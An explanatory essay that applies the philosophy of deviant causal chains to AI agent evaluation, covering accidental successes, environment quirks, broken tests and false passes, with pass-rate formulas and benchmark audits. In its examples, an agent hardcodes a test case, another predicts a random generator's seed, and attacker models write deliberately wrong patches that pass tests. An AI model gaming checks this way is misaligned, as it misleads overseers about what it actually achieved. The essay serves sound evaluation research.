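# When outcome grades and rewards credit success reached by accident

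## What it means to succeed by the wrong route

An outcome grade is a score that depends only on the final result of an attempt at a task, such as whether an answer is correct or whether a repaired program passes its tests. AI developers use outcome grades to measure what their systems can do and to reward them during training. This causes problems when an attempt succeeds for the wrong reason, because the system was lucky, exploited a quirk of its environment, or got past a faulty check. The attempt then gets the same grade as competent work, and training makes the system more likely to repeat whatever it did.

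Philosophers met a version of this difficulty in the 1960s, while trying to explain what makes an action intentional. They kept finding cases in which a person wants a result, does something to get it and gets it, yet does not achieve it intentionally. They call the sequences of events in these cases deviant causal chains.

### Deviant causal chains

The most common account of intentional action is the causal theory, whose modern form comes from the philosopher Donald Davidson. On this theory, a person's action is intentional when it has the right mental causes, typically a desire for some end and a belief that the action will achieve it, or an intention that arises from the two.

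Davidson argued that the reasons a person acts on cause the action. He insisted on this because people often have reasons they don't act on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* gives the example of Larry, who goes to Gus the Barber. Larry wants a haircut and believes Gus can give him one. He might also want a bottle of cream soda and believe Gus sells it. Either desire, with its belief, would make sense of the trip. If Larry went only for the haircut, then on Davidson's view his desire for a haircut caused him to go and his desire for cream soda did not.

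Suppose we define an intentional action as an event caused by certain mental states. We can then construct counterexamples by keeping the mental states and the event but connecting them through a freak chain of causes.

Davidson (1973) himself gave the best-known example of a deviant causal chain in *Freedom to Act*. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his hands loosen. His desire and belief cause the very movement they would justify, but he never chose to let go. This is basic deviance, in which the chain goes wrong between the person's mind and the first thing the person would have done, so no action takes place.

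Davidson borrowed another case from Daniel Bennett. A man shoots at someone, meaning to kill him, and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The man clearly acted, since he pulled the trigger on purpose. The causal chain goes wrong later, between the shot and the death. This is a case of consequential deviance, in which an agent acts as intended and the intended result follows, but by a causal route too accidental for the result to count as achieved intentionally.

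The distinction depends on whether the agent has already acted when things go astray, not on whether the odd event happens inside or outside the body. Davidson's own labels, "internal" and "external", can suggest otherwise. Keil's *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?* repeats an example of Ralf Stoecker's that supports this. A man tries to cure his nausea by injecting himself with a substance that does nothing. He is so clumsy with the needle that the pain makes him vomit, and the vomiting cures him. Everything odd happens inside his body, but the case is the same kind as the wild pigs case because he had already acted when things went astray.

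### Wanted and caused, but not achieved intentionally

Why deny that the gunman killed his victim intentionally? He wanted the death and he caused it, at least by the test courts ordinarily apply, which is whether the death would have happened without his actions.

Bernstein (2018), in *Deviant Causation and the Law*, gives another version of the case. Assassin A shoots at Victim and misses. The noise wakes Assassin B, whom a different agency has sent to kill the same person, and B shoots Victim dead. If A had not fired, Victim would have lived. So A intended the death, took a real step towards it and caused it, and Victim even died by gunshot, as A had planned. Bernstein holds that A is guilty only of an attempt, but the usual legal definitions make A's crime a completed one, because they require only an intention, an act and a result. Bernstein thinks the law makes this mistake because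 it separates attempts from completed crimes by whether the outcome occurred.

The definitions leave out the connection between how A meant to cause the death and how it happened. Davidson discusses a proposal of this kind by David Armstrong, which requires the chain of events leading to the result to match, at least roughly, the agent's reasoning about how to get it. The gunman reasoned that pulling the trigger would fire the gun, that the bullet would enter the victim's body, and that the wound would kill him, but the last step never happened.

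*Intentional Action, Deviance, and Causation* (Barry, 2009) describes the missing element as control. In its example, a terrible basketball player throws the ball wildly, hoping for a basket, and the ball veers off to the right. An onlooker falls over laughing and hits a switch, which turns on a fan that blows the ball into the hoop. The player wanted the basket and threw in order to get it, but the throw did not guide the ball there. Barry adds that this is a problem for more than the causal theory. Philosophers who explain actions by their goals and deny that such explanations are causal also have to say why a goal can explain a result in the wrong way.

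Armstrong's proposal depends on the word "roughly". Keil points out that hardly anything happens exactly as planned, because a plan always has less detail than the events that follow. A footballer whose shot goes in after a slight deflection off the goalkeeper still scored intentionally, but the proposal leaves open how much deflection would be too much. Carl Ginet's condition that "one must not be too lucky" is right but mostly restates the problem. Keil prefers Christoph Lumer's test of whether the agent, if warned of the complication, would have gone ahead in the same way. The footballer would have. The gunman's case is less clear, since he might well have fired just the same if he had known the pigs would kill his victim.

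Surprise alone does not make a success deviant either. If something unforeseen happens and the agent notices, adjusts and so gets the result, the result is still the agent's doing. Keil calls a success deviant only when the agent cannot fit the incident into the plan and the result comes about anyway, so that the agent is merely "nature's handyman".

Davidson was unsure whether anyone could solve the wild pigs case, and he thought the climber's case insurmountable. Many philosophers agree that consequential deviance, as in the pigs case, is easier to handle, because requiring the result to follow the agent's plan seems to rule it out. The climber's case needs a different requirement, and one suggestion is responsiveness. A person who lets go on purpose would move differently if the rope turned out to be sticky, and the unnerved climber would not.

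Markus Schlosser disagreed in 2007, arguing that the accepted solution for consequential deviance implicitly contains one for basic deviance, so the climber is no more troublesome than the pigs. Keil thinks the pigs are the harder case. A physiologist might one day find an anomaly in the climber's motor control, as Alfred Mele has suggested. There is no anomaly to find in the gunman, whose deliberation and trigger finger both worked as they should, and nature has no "normal" course from which the pigs departed. On Keil's account, the gunman had no list of possible complications beforehand, only an unspoken assumption that things would go smoothly, so he can say what went wrong only afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no agreed solution to the problem of deviance.

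If Keil is right about hindsight, that is a problem for anyone who has to specify in advance which routes to a result should count, including people who score AI systems.

### Episodes, policies and rewards

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a language model, that works on a task over many steps, reading files, running commands, and choosing what to do next based on the results. Whether such a program has intentions is disputed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, there is no obvious obstacle to saying it does for philosophers who attribute mental states wherever doing so predicts behaviour well, but the matter is far from clear for those who also require the right kind of internal states. Consequential deviance in the strict sense may therefore not apply to software, but the comparison requires only a goal, actions directed at it, and a result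 that may or may not come about because of those actions.

An episode is one complete attempt at a task. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide to testing agents, calls this a "trial". The guide also distinguishes the transcript, the full record of what the agent wrote and did, from the outcome, the state of things at the end. An agent that books flights may finish by writing that the flight is booked. That message is part of the transcript, while the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

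A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Because an agent chooses its actions according to these probabilities, it can take different routes on different attempts at the same task, and can succeed on one and fail on the next.

The verifier is the program or model that determines whether an episode earns the grade or reward. It might be a line of code that compares an answer with the correct one, a suite of tests, or a second language model with a list of criteria. When the score depends only on the final result, it is an outcome grade, and it is usually 1 or 0.

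A reward is a number that a training procedure uses to change the policy, so that actions in highly rewarded episodes become more likely. An outcome grade, which people use in a test to learn about the agent, becomes a reward when someone trains on it, even if the number is the same.

### A sound repair

Suppose an agent has to repair a program that counts the days from one date to another. A user has complained that it gives two days from 28 February to 1 March 2100, when the right answer is one. The verifier is a set of tests that compare the program's answers with the correct ones for various pairs of dates, including the pair in the complaint. The grade is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. This is a common way to grade coding agents. In SWE-bench Verified, long a standard benchmark of repairs to real software, a solution passes only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking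 any that passed before.

In the sound version of the story, the agent first runs the program on the two dates and also gets the wrong answer. It searches the code for where the program sets the length of February and finds a function that treats every fourth year as a leap year. Century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400, so 2000 was a leap year and 2100 will not be. The agent adds the missing exception and reruns the program, which now gives one day. It also checks that February 2000 still has 29 days, then stops. The verifier runs the tests, all of them pass, and the grade is 1.

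This is a sound success, meaning an episode in which the agent reaches the goal because of what it did to reach it. Without the edit, the program would go wrong again. If the fault had been in another function, an agent working this way would have looked there and edited something else. The unnerved climber lacks this responsiveness. The tests pass because the program now has the right rule for leap years, which is what the agent made the edit to achieve.

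None of this affects the grade, because the verifier runs the finished code and doesn't use the transcript. Any other episode that ended with the tests passing would also have earned a 1, even if they passed because of an accident, a quirk of the test machine or a broken test.

There are still good reasons to grade this way. Anthropic lists speed, low cost, objectivity and reproducibility among the strengths of checks written in code. Rules about the route can also penalize an agent for taking a good route that nobody expected. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 solved a flight-booking problem in one benchmark by using a loophole in the booking policy. This counted as a failure on the benchmark, though Anthropic considered the solution better for the user. The route surprised the evaluators, but the model did not take it by accident, so it was not deviant in the philosophers'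 sense.

Keil considers and rejects the idea of an intention to bring about a state while accepting any incident that helps to reach it. No success could be deviant for a person with that intention, because no route would be wrong. Keil doubts that anybody has such intentions, because they would blur the difference between what we do and what happens to us. An outcome grade works this way, however. It depends only on whether the result occurred, while achieving something intentionally also depends on how the result came about.

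## Accidents, quirks and broken checks

Other episodes besides the sound repair of the date program would also earn a grade of 1. Suppose the same agent gets the same complaint about 28 February to 1 March 2100 but goes wrong this time. Here are three ways that could happen with every test still passing at the end.

The agent might wrongly decide that the program misreads the year 2100 when a user types it in. It then rewrites the function that reads dates to use the programming language's built-in date tools. The program now subtracts one built-in date from another, so it uses the language's own calendar, which has the correct leap-year rule. It no longer calls its faulty function, and it gives the correct answer of one day on any machine. The agent removed the bug by accident, while trying to correct an error that didn't exist in a different function.

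Or the agent might find the faulty function and replace it. The new version counts the seconds between the two midnights in the machine's local time, divides by 86,400 (the seconds in an ordinary day) and drops the remainder. The program counts correctly on the test machine because that machine happens to run on universal time, which has no summer time. On a machine set to New York time, the day the clocks go forward is an hour short, so the program would count 30 days from 1 March to 1 April instead of 31.

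Or the agent might make the program print the two dates next to the count, to see whether the program reads them correctly. It then edits an old copy of the leap-year function, which the program doesn't use, and stops. The program now prints "28 February to 1 March 2100: 2 days". The test for this pair should compare the count with 1, but it only searches the printed line for the digit 1, which occurs in the date. The test failed when the program printed just "2 days". It now passes even though the bug is still there, so it is a broken check.

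### Deviant successes and false passes

In both the accident and the quirk, the program on the test machine does count correctly. These are deviant successes, episodes in which the agent actually reaches the goal by accident or through a quirk. They resemble Davidson's wild pigs case because the result came about in a way the agent did not have in mind.

A broken check can produce a false pass, an episode in which the agent does not reach the goal but the verifier passes it. People often confuse false passes with accidental successes, since in both cases the agent gets a grade of 1 that it did not deserve. A better test would catch a false pass, because the program still gives the wrong answer. After an accidental success the program behaves correctly, so no test of the finished program would reveal the accident.

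The verdict also depends on how we describe the goal. If the goal is only "make the tests pass", the broken check is a deviant success, since the agent wanted the tests to pass and acted on that, and they passed because of a digit in a date. If the goal is "make the program count correctly wherever people use it", the quirk is a false pass, since the program fails in New York. If the goal is "remove the wrong leap-year rule from the code", even the accident falls short, because the faulty function is still in the file and a later change might call it. The agents in the philosophers' cases have their own goals, but someone else sets an AI agent's task, and the agent may be pursuing something narrower.

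Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) draw a related distinction in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. Outcome validity requires that a positive grade indicate success at the task, and task validity requires that an agent succeed at the task if and only if it has the ability in question. A false pass violates outcome validity. Quirks mostly threaten task validity, since an agent can succeed by relying on the quirk instead of the skill. An accident can happen even in a benchmark that meets both conditions about as well as any could, because a lucky edit is always possible.

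*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes a circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved on a reconfigurable chip to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one. His evolutionary algorithm repeatedly varied the best of many candidate designs, and after 5,000 generations the circuit did the task perfectly. But it worked only at the temperature of the laboratory and relied on manufacturing peculiarities of that one chip. It also performed worse when Thompson disabled parts that had no connection to the main circuit.

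The same collection describes a broken check used with GenProg, a system that repairs programs by a similar evolutionary method. GenProg had to fix a faulty sorting program, and the tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. It made the program return an empty list every time, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order.

An agent can get a false pass without doing anything wrong. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) reports that MedAgentBench, which tests agents on simulated medical records, returns a success message when an agent asks to add an entry, but doesn't write the entry. The graders check the transcript instead of the record, so an agent that sends exactly the right request passes even though the record is unchanged.

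Accidents are harder to document because someone has to establish why the agent made the edit that worked. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) applies the label "Lucky Passes" to 10.7% of the passing coding episodes it scored. But the score measures disorder, such as blind retries and missing verification, and a disorderly agent can still find the real fault.

### Four tests

These cases differ in whether the agent actually reached the goal, whether a fresh attempt would reach it, whether the result would survive without the quirk in the environment, and whether the agent intended to take the route it did.

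| Episode | Goal reached in fact? | Would a fresh attempt reach it? | Would it survive without the peculiarity? | Did the agent aim at this route? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound repair | Yes | Usually | Yes, it depends on none | Yes |
| Accident | Yes | Only with similar luck | Yes, the program works on any machine | No |
| Quirk | Yes, on the test machine | Yes, on the same machine | No | Partly: it meant to count seconds, but not to rely on the clock setting |
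| Broken check | No | Only if it worked differently | There is no success to survive, and a stricter test would end the pass | No |

No single question is enough to tell whether a success was accidental. Asking whether the agent can repeat it could rule out a sound repair, since a weak agent might find the real fault on only one attempt in ten. It could also let through a quirk, which can work every time as long as nobody changes the machine. Asking whether the result would survive a change runs into Keil's point about hindsight, because somebody has to think of the peculiarity first, and few test writers would have thought of summer time.

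An agent's route to success can differ from its plan to varying degrees. Bernstein distinguishes deviant chains that closely resemble the planned one, as when a second assassin's bullet does what the first assassin's should have done, from chains of a quite different type, such as a stampede. The quirk is the milder kind of deviance, because the agent meant to count seconds and did get the answer by counting them. In the accident, hardly anything about the route matches what the agent had in mind.

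### What the agent was after

An agent can also get a false pass on purpose. Suppose it adds a line that returns 1 whenever the dates are 28 February and 1 March 2100, without changing the leap-year rule. The program is still wrong for other dates, as in the broken check. But this agent passed in the way it intended, so the pass was not accidental. To tell this from an honest mistake, we need an account of what an agent is aiming at, preferably one that doesn't depend on settling whether software has a mind.

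*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention using structural causal influence models, which are diagrams of cause and effect containing the agent's decisions, chance events, and utilities, the numbers that measure how well things go for the agent. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make the other action just as good. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. He intended to get the money, because he would have no reason to light the fire if he were sure of the money anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still want to light the fire if the car were sure to burn anyway.

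The formal version compares the agent's policy π with an alternative π′. Let Y be a set of outcomes, let W be the settings (the ways the random events might turn out) in which the agent means to cause them, and let EU be expected utility. The condition is:

EU(π) ≤ EU(π′, with Y fixed in the settings W at the values π would give it)

An agent following π intentionally causes an outcome in a given setting if the outcome belongs to such a Y, the setting belongs to the corresponding W, and no smaller choice of outcomes and settings satisfies the condition. The last requirement excludes side effects and lucky outcomes. Suppose a spy sends signals to lure submarines into a minefield. If in some settings the signal never arrives and a submarine enters the minefield at random, the spy did not intentionally cause its arrival, because it would have gone there whatever the spy did.

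Ward and colleagues say this definition covers the intention with which an agent acts, which they distinguish from intentional action. The diagram represents the world as the agent believes it to be. In a case they take from the philosophical literature, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, gets so nervous that he loses control of the car, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Louis did not believe the pedestrian was his uncle, so on this definition he did not intentionally cause the death. The definition gets the case right because of what Louis believed, and it does not separately require the real chain of events to match the plan.

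It still helps with the question about the route if we apply it to each link in the chain as well as to the final result. In the accident, the agent intended the program to count correctly, since it would have left the code alone if a correct count were guaranteed. The edit fixed the program because it stopped the program from calling the leap-year function. The agent saw nothing wrong with that function, so a guarantee that the program would stop calling it would not have given the agent any more reason to leave the code alone. The agent therefore intended the correct count but not the change that produced it, whereas in the sound repair it intended both.

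The definition also distinguishes the cheat from the honest agent. If both were sure the tests would pass whatever they did, the cheat would have no reason to add its line, but the honest agent would still want to repair the program.

We can't usually inspect an AI system's beliefs, so Ward and colleagues give a second, behavioural definition. An observer fixes an outcome in the environment and sees whether the agent acts differently. They prove that the two definitions agree if the agent always does as well as possible under such changes and switches policy only when the new one does strictly better.

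They apply this to CoinRun, a video game in which the player should collect a coin. In the usual version, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. Other researchers had trained an agent on this version and then put the coin directly in front of the agent. It ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level, so on the behavioural definition it had never intended to get the coin. An agent that had trained with coins in many places did change its behaviour when the coin was moved.

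The CoinRun agent had learned the wrong goal, and nothing in training would have shown this. It could reach the coin repeatedly, but its route worked only because of where the designers had put the coin. This resembles a quirk, except that the agent has a different goal from the intended one. The agent in the date example is trying to make the program count correctly, but does not account for the fact that its method depends on the clock setting. The CoinRun agent was never trying to reach the coin, so if the coin is moved, it still pursues its own goal as competently as before.

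The behavioural test can mislead, because guaranteeing an outcome may change other things too. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make the explosive, GPT-4 refused. The test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives, but the extra sentence more plausibly made GPT-4 recognise what the text was, or put avoiding harm ahead of being helpful.

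Evaluators who have only records of agents' actions face the same problem. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, audited 2,385 such records from 15 benchmarks. For each flaw that could inflate a score, they recorded whether the agent ignored it, met it passively, used it actively or engineered something around it. They did not count cases where an agent read a hidden file but did not use it.

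An empty submission received full marks on a benchmark called WildClawBench. In another case, an agent had to choose repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, which a program produced from a random number generator. Without opening any forbidden files, the agent searched about 200,000 possible starting values for the generator until one reproduced the first round almost exactly, and then picked the best option in every round. Better isolation or less predictable generators would stop this agent, but only a check on the scoring itself would prevent an empty submission from receiving full marks.

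### An agent that does nothing

Inaction can earn credit even when the verifier works as intended. *τ-bench* (2024) is a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop and must follow company rules. Some customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the correct result is then an unchanged booking. Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that returned only empty responses. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed about 35%.

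On these tasks the database ends up in the right state, so in a narrow sense the goal is reached. Every fresh attempt would give the same result, but the agent fails if we replace the forbidden request with a permitted one. The case fits the philosophers' idea of consequential deviance badly, because that idea requires an action and here the result holds without one. If the goal is "leave the booking alone", the agent succeeds trivially. If it is "deal with the customer properly", the episode is a false pass, because nobody looked up the rule or told the customer about it.

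Zhu and colleagues classify this as a failure of task validity, since an agent can pass without knowing anything about ticketing rules. The database check works as designed, but a good refusal leaves the database in the same state as doing nothing. Some of the do-nothing agent's 38% may also come from faulty answer keys rather than from requests that the rules forbid, because Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page lists 24 of the 50 original airline tasks as having known problems, including wrong keys.

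### Games and simulators

Researchers encountered the problem of quirks early on, in video games. The Arcade Learning Environment lets AI agents play games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s console, through an emulator. The original version was deterministic, so the same actions from the start of a game always led to the same outcome. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) describes the Brute, an algorithm designed to exploit this. The Brute keeps a tree of everything it has tried, replays the best sequence so far and occasionally makes a random move to look for a better one. In the game Asterix it averaged 6,909 points, while DQN, an agent that learns to play from the images on the screen, averaged 3,501.

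An early remedy was to start each game with a random number of idle steps, but the game was still deterministic after that, and methods like the Brute still did well. A later remedy, "sticky actions", gives the emulator a 25% chance at each step of repeating the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. With sticky actions, the Brute's Asterix score fell to 308, while DQN still scored 3,123. Testing whether a result depended on the emulator's determinism became routine, and *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for reinforcement learning research, switched sticky actions on by default.

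Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained an agent to play Q\*bert, a game about hopping around a pyramid of platforms. The agent finished the first level and then jumped around in a seemingly random way. For reasons they could not explain, the game did not move on to the next level, the platforms began to blink, and the agent collected close to a million points. When they ran the same network 30 times from different starting conditions, 22 runs scored low. So the quirk usually did not recur on a fresh attempt, whereas the Brute's replay worked every time until somebody changed the emulator.

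The same researchers found another agent that repeatedly lured an enemy into following it off the edge. They explain that the agent loses a life each time but gains enough points for the kill to earn an extra one, which would make this a dull but legal way to play. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* instead attributes the trick to a bug that stops the game counting the lost life, which would make it a quirk of the game.

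In a simulator, the verifier and the world it measures can be parts of the same program, which makes quirks and broken checks hard to tell apart. In 1997 Robert Feldt was evolving software to brake aircraft as they land on a carrier. Near-perfect solutions appeared suspiciously early. They applied a force so large that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded it as zero, which meant no stress on the aircraft or the pilot. Because Feldt wanted a way to stop real aircraft, this was a false pass, even though the plane arguably stopped gently inside the simulation.

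Robotics researchers still have this problem. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) mentions a project that let a coding agent improve its program against a success check. The project's researchers disqualified two solutions for reading the simulator's internal state or searching exhaustively.

### Sound solutions that fail the check

Verifiers also make the opposite mistake, rejecting valid successes. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) examined OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on a computer. Human reviewers found no false passes among the episodes the test scripts had accepted, but the scripts had rejected some that should have passed. In one case an agent deliberately completed the task by typing commands instead of clicking through the graphical interface. The script failed it because the test's author had not allowed for that method.

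The flight-booking solution by Claude Opus 4.5 is harder to judge. The airline's rules did not allow changes to a basic economy ticket, so the benchmark expected a refusal. The model instead upgraded the customer to a higher cabin, which the rules allowed, and then changed the flights. Anthropic called the solution "insightful (and legitimate)" in its announcement, according to dave.engineer's *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025). But in its system card, a technical report on the model, it described the behaviour as exploiting a loophole, in a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.5*.

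Neither description is simply wrong, because the airline's purpose was unclear. An upgrade respects the rule if its purpose is to stop people changing cheap tickets without paying more, but gets round it if the purpose is to stop such changes altogether. Anthropic found that the model stopped using the trick once the policy's stated purpose was to rule out every way of modifying the ticket.

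## What a pass rate measures

An agent's pass rate on a benchmark is the share of its episodes that get a grade of 1. It usually differs from the share of tasks the agent can do, although people tend to read it that way. Accidents, quirks and broken checks add to the pass rate, and checks sometimes lower it by rejecting good work.

### From successes to passes

Let s be the share of episodes in which the agent really reaches the goal. Let f be the rate at which failures pass, meaning the chance that an episode passes when the agent has not reached the goal. Suppose for the moment that every real success passes. The passes then consist of the real successes, s, and a fraction f of the remaining 1 − s episodes:

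observed pass rate = s + (1 − s)f

Suppose an agent reaches the goal in half of its episodes, and the check passes every success and a fifth of the failures. The pass rate is 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.60. Suppose also that a tenth of the real successes are accidents, like the episode in which the agent fixed the date program while trying to correct a different function. Out of 100 episodes, 60 then pass, of which 45 are sound successes, 5 are accidents and 10 are false passes. Three quarters of the passing episodes are therefore sound.

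A better check lowers f. With a perfect check, f is 0 and the pass rate falls to 0.50, but it still counts the 5 accidental successes. The formula doesn't include the proportion of accidents, so nobody can calculate it from the pass rate, however good the check is.

Real successes can also fail the check. If they do so at a rate r, the pass rate becomes s(1 − r) + (1 − s)f, which we can rearrange:

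observed pass rate = f + (1 − f − r)s

This form is useful for comparing agents. With f = 0.20 and r = 0.10, an agent that really succeeds 50% of the time gets a pass rate of 55%, and one that really succeeds 60% of the time gets 62%, so a true gap of 10 points shrinks to 7. Even this assumes that f and r are the same for both agents, which they need not be. An agent that fails mostly by crashing will have an f near zero, while f could be high for an agent whose failures are nearly right.

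Which error is more common depends on the kind of check. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty verifiers. Programs that compare the final answer to a maths problem with a reference answer rarely accept a wrong answer, but they often reject a right one because of its format, for instance "1/2" where the reference has "0.5". On one set of 500 maths problems, such a program rejected 10.4% of the correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. Test suites for code mostly make the opposite error and accept incorrect code.

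### Guessing and repetition

With multiple-choice questions we can often calculate f instead of measuring it. Let s now be the share of questions to which a model knows the answer, so that a lucky guess counts as a failure that passes. If the model picks at random among four options whenever it doesn't know, f is 1/4. A model that gets 70% right must then satisfy s + (1 − s)/4 = 0.70, which gives s = 0.60. In general, with m options and a share p of correct answers:

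share known = (p − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

So 10 of the 70 correct answers in every 100 were lucky guesses. This correction assumes that the model either knows the answer or guesses blindly. A model that can always rule out two of the four options guesses right half the time, so a score of 70% would mean it knew only 40% of the answers. Adly, Samy and Fawzy (2025), who trained a medical model on multiple-choice questions in *Gazal-R1*, acknowledge that a model can reach the right option through incorrect reasoning.

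Asking the same question several times exposes this kind of luck. Someone who guesses blindly among four options gets a question right three times in a row 1 time in 64. If we credit only questions answered correctly all three times, the model that knows 60% scores about 60.6%, so the correction for guessing is hardly needed.

Repetition works here because each guess is a fresh draw, and repetition can expose only luck that varies from one attempt to the next. It would not expose the date program's broken test, which searched the printed line for the digit 1. The date contains that digit on every run, so the agent's useless edit would pass every time. Repetition may not expose accidents either. The agent that misdiagnosed the year 2100 has the same policy on its next attempt, so it might make the same wrong diagnosis and again repair the program by mistake.

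Evaluators often count a problem as solved if any of N attempts succeeds, a measure called pass@N, instead of requiring every attempt to succeed. This can be useful, since a person might be happy to pick the one good answer out of ten, but it makes success by luck more likely. Someone guessing blindly among four options has a 1 in 64 chance of being right on all three of three attempts, but a 37 in 64 chance of being right at least once.

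### Wrong patches that pass

Nobody can calculate f for code, so researchers have to look for wrong patches (proposed changes to a program) that passed. In research on automatic program repair, a plausible patch passes a given set of tests, and a correct patch makes the program do what it should on every input it is meant to handle. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 studies of the difference. In one early setup for the PHP language, the patched interpreter took part in judging the tests, so a faulty patch could corrupt its own result. Novice programmers also wrote patches that passed the tests they had and failed others. In the search spaces of two older repair systems, wrong patches that passed outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude, so a system that tries patches until one passes is likely to stop at a wrong one.

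In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified. They had a language model write tests for the lines of code that the original tests never ran. The model then wrote deliberately wrong patches that still passed, and added tests to catch them. Of 11,041 patches from the 30 leading agents that had passed the original tests, 2,184 (19.78%) failed the new ones. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

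The 19.78% figure is the share of passes that were false, not f, the share of failures that passed. We can get f for the top agent from the formula. If its true success rate is 62.2%, then 37.8% of its episodes were failures, and 16.6% of all its episodes were failures that passed. So f was about 0.44.

That calculation is only as reliable as the new tests. In Yu and colleagues' example, the task was to change how Django, a framework for building websites, passes a database password to another program, using a route that accepts only text. The reference fix, written by Django's developers, converts the password to text in case it is, say, a number. The original test tried only a text password, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. They would fail on numeric passwords, but the request, at least as Yu and colleagues summarise it, did not mention them. A strict reader would call these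 false passes, though the agents arguably did what they were asked to do.

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, tried to find out how many tasks have tests that a wrong patch can pass. He gave a language model the task, its tests and part of the reference fix, and told it to write patches that would pass without solving the problem. He counted a patch as wrong only if it behaved differently from the reference fix when he ran both on the same inputs. One patch set a security option only for the exact file names in the test.

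With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, a wrong patch passed on 11 of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks (22.4%). With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the average over three runs was 57.8%. The first version of Rajan's paper gave a rate of 28.6%, and other publications still quote figures close to it. That rate was too high because it counted 14 tasks, and on three of them the attacker, though trying to cheat, had passed only by fixing the program.

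These rates are per task, so they cannot be used as f in the formula. A task counts against the benchmark if one deliberately wrong patch passes, even if the tests would stop every wrong patch that an honest agent is likely to write. The rate also depends on the attacker, as the jump from 22.4% to 57.8% shows. And a patch that behaves differently from the reference is not necessarily wrong. If we count only differences on inputs that the task description mentions, Rajan's 22.4% falls to 8.2%.

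An auditor has to examine the passing work of ordinary agents to learn which errors the tests miss. *TestJack* (2026) describes a system in which one language model writes new tests from the task's stated requirements and another reviews them. According to Rajan, the system refuted 34.4% of 4,487 passing episodes on five benchmarks, and 43.5% of those on a benchmark called DeepSWE. Rajan examined 1,344 passing patches on DeepSWE himself and confirmed only 12 (0.9%) as wrong.

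Most of the difference between the two results probably comes from what each audit counted as wrong. In Rajan's own audit, 542 of the 1,344 patches, about 40%, behaved differently from the reference on at least one requirement stated in the task. He then had two language models screen these differences, and they agreed that 47 patches were wrong. A stricter review confirmed 12, judged 20 harmless and left 15 undecided. He describes his count as a lower bound, and no person labelled any of the cases. The two audits also used different models, episodes and rules, so the similarity between 40% and 43.5% may be partly a coincidence. Still, auditors seem to agree fairly well on how the programs behave and much less on what the tasks required.

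None of these audits measures how often a program is repaired by accident, because such a program passes correct tests too. The one-tenth rate in the worked example above is an assumption, and no one seems to have measured the real rate. The closest figure is the share of "Lucky Passes" in AgentLens, but that measures how disorderly an episode was.

### After SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI had audited 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Most of the flaws made correct solutions fail. In one task, the tests imported a function called get_annotation, a name that isn't in the task description, so a correct fix that used another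 name would fail. On these tasks r is high, which lowers the pass rate, while wrong patches that pass the tests raise it.

OpenAI also found that the models had seen some of the answers. Every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact wording from the description, for at least some tasks. Its own GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that it had considered almost impossible. One of them required a new parameter called edit_only, which the description does not spell out, and GPT-5.2's reasoning includes a note that the parameter may have been added in about version 4.1 of Django. This success is more like a quirk than a false pass. The patch works, but the success depends on this benchmark's solutions being on the public internet and would not carry over to a new bug.

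OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in its place. Leading models' scores on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. OpenAI's automated review found that the main flaw in 4.1% of tasks was tests that check too little, so that incomplete fixes can pass. Human engineers put the figure at 9.4%. The benchmark's maintainers have since repaired or retired 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan attacked 100 tasks from the repaired version and still got a wrong patch past the tests on 23 of them.

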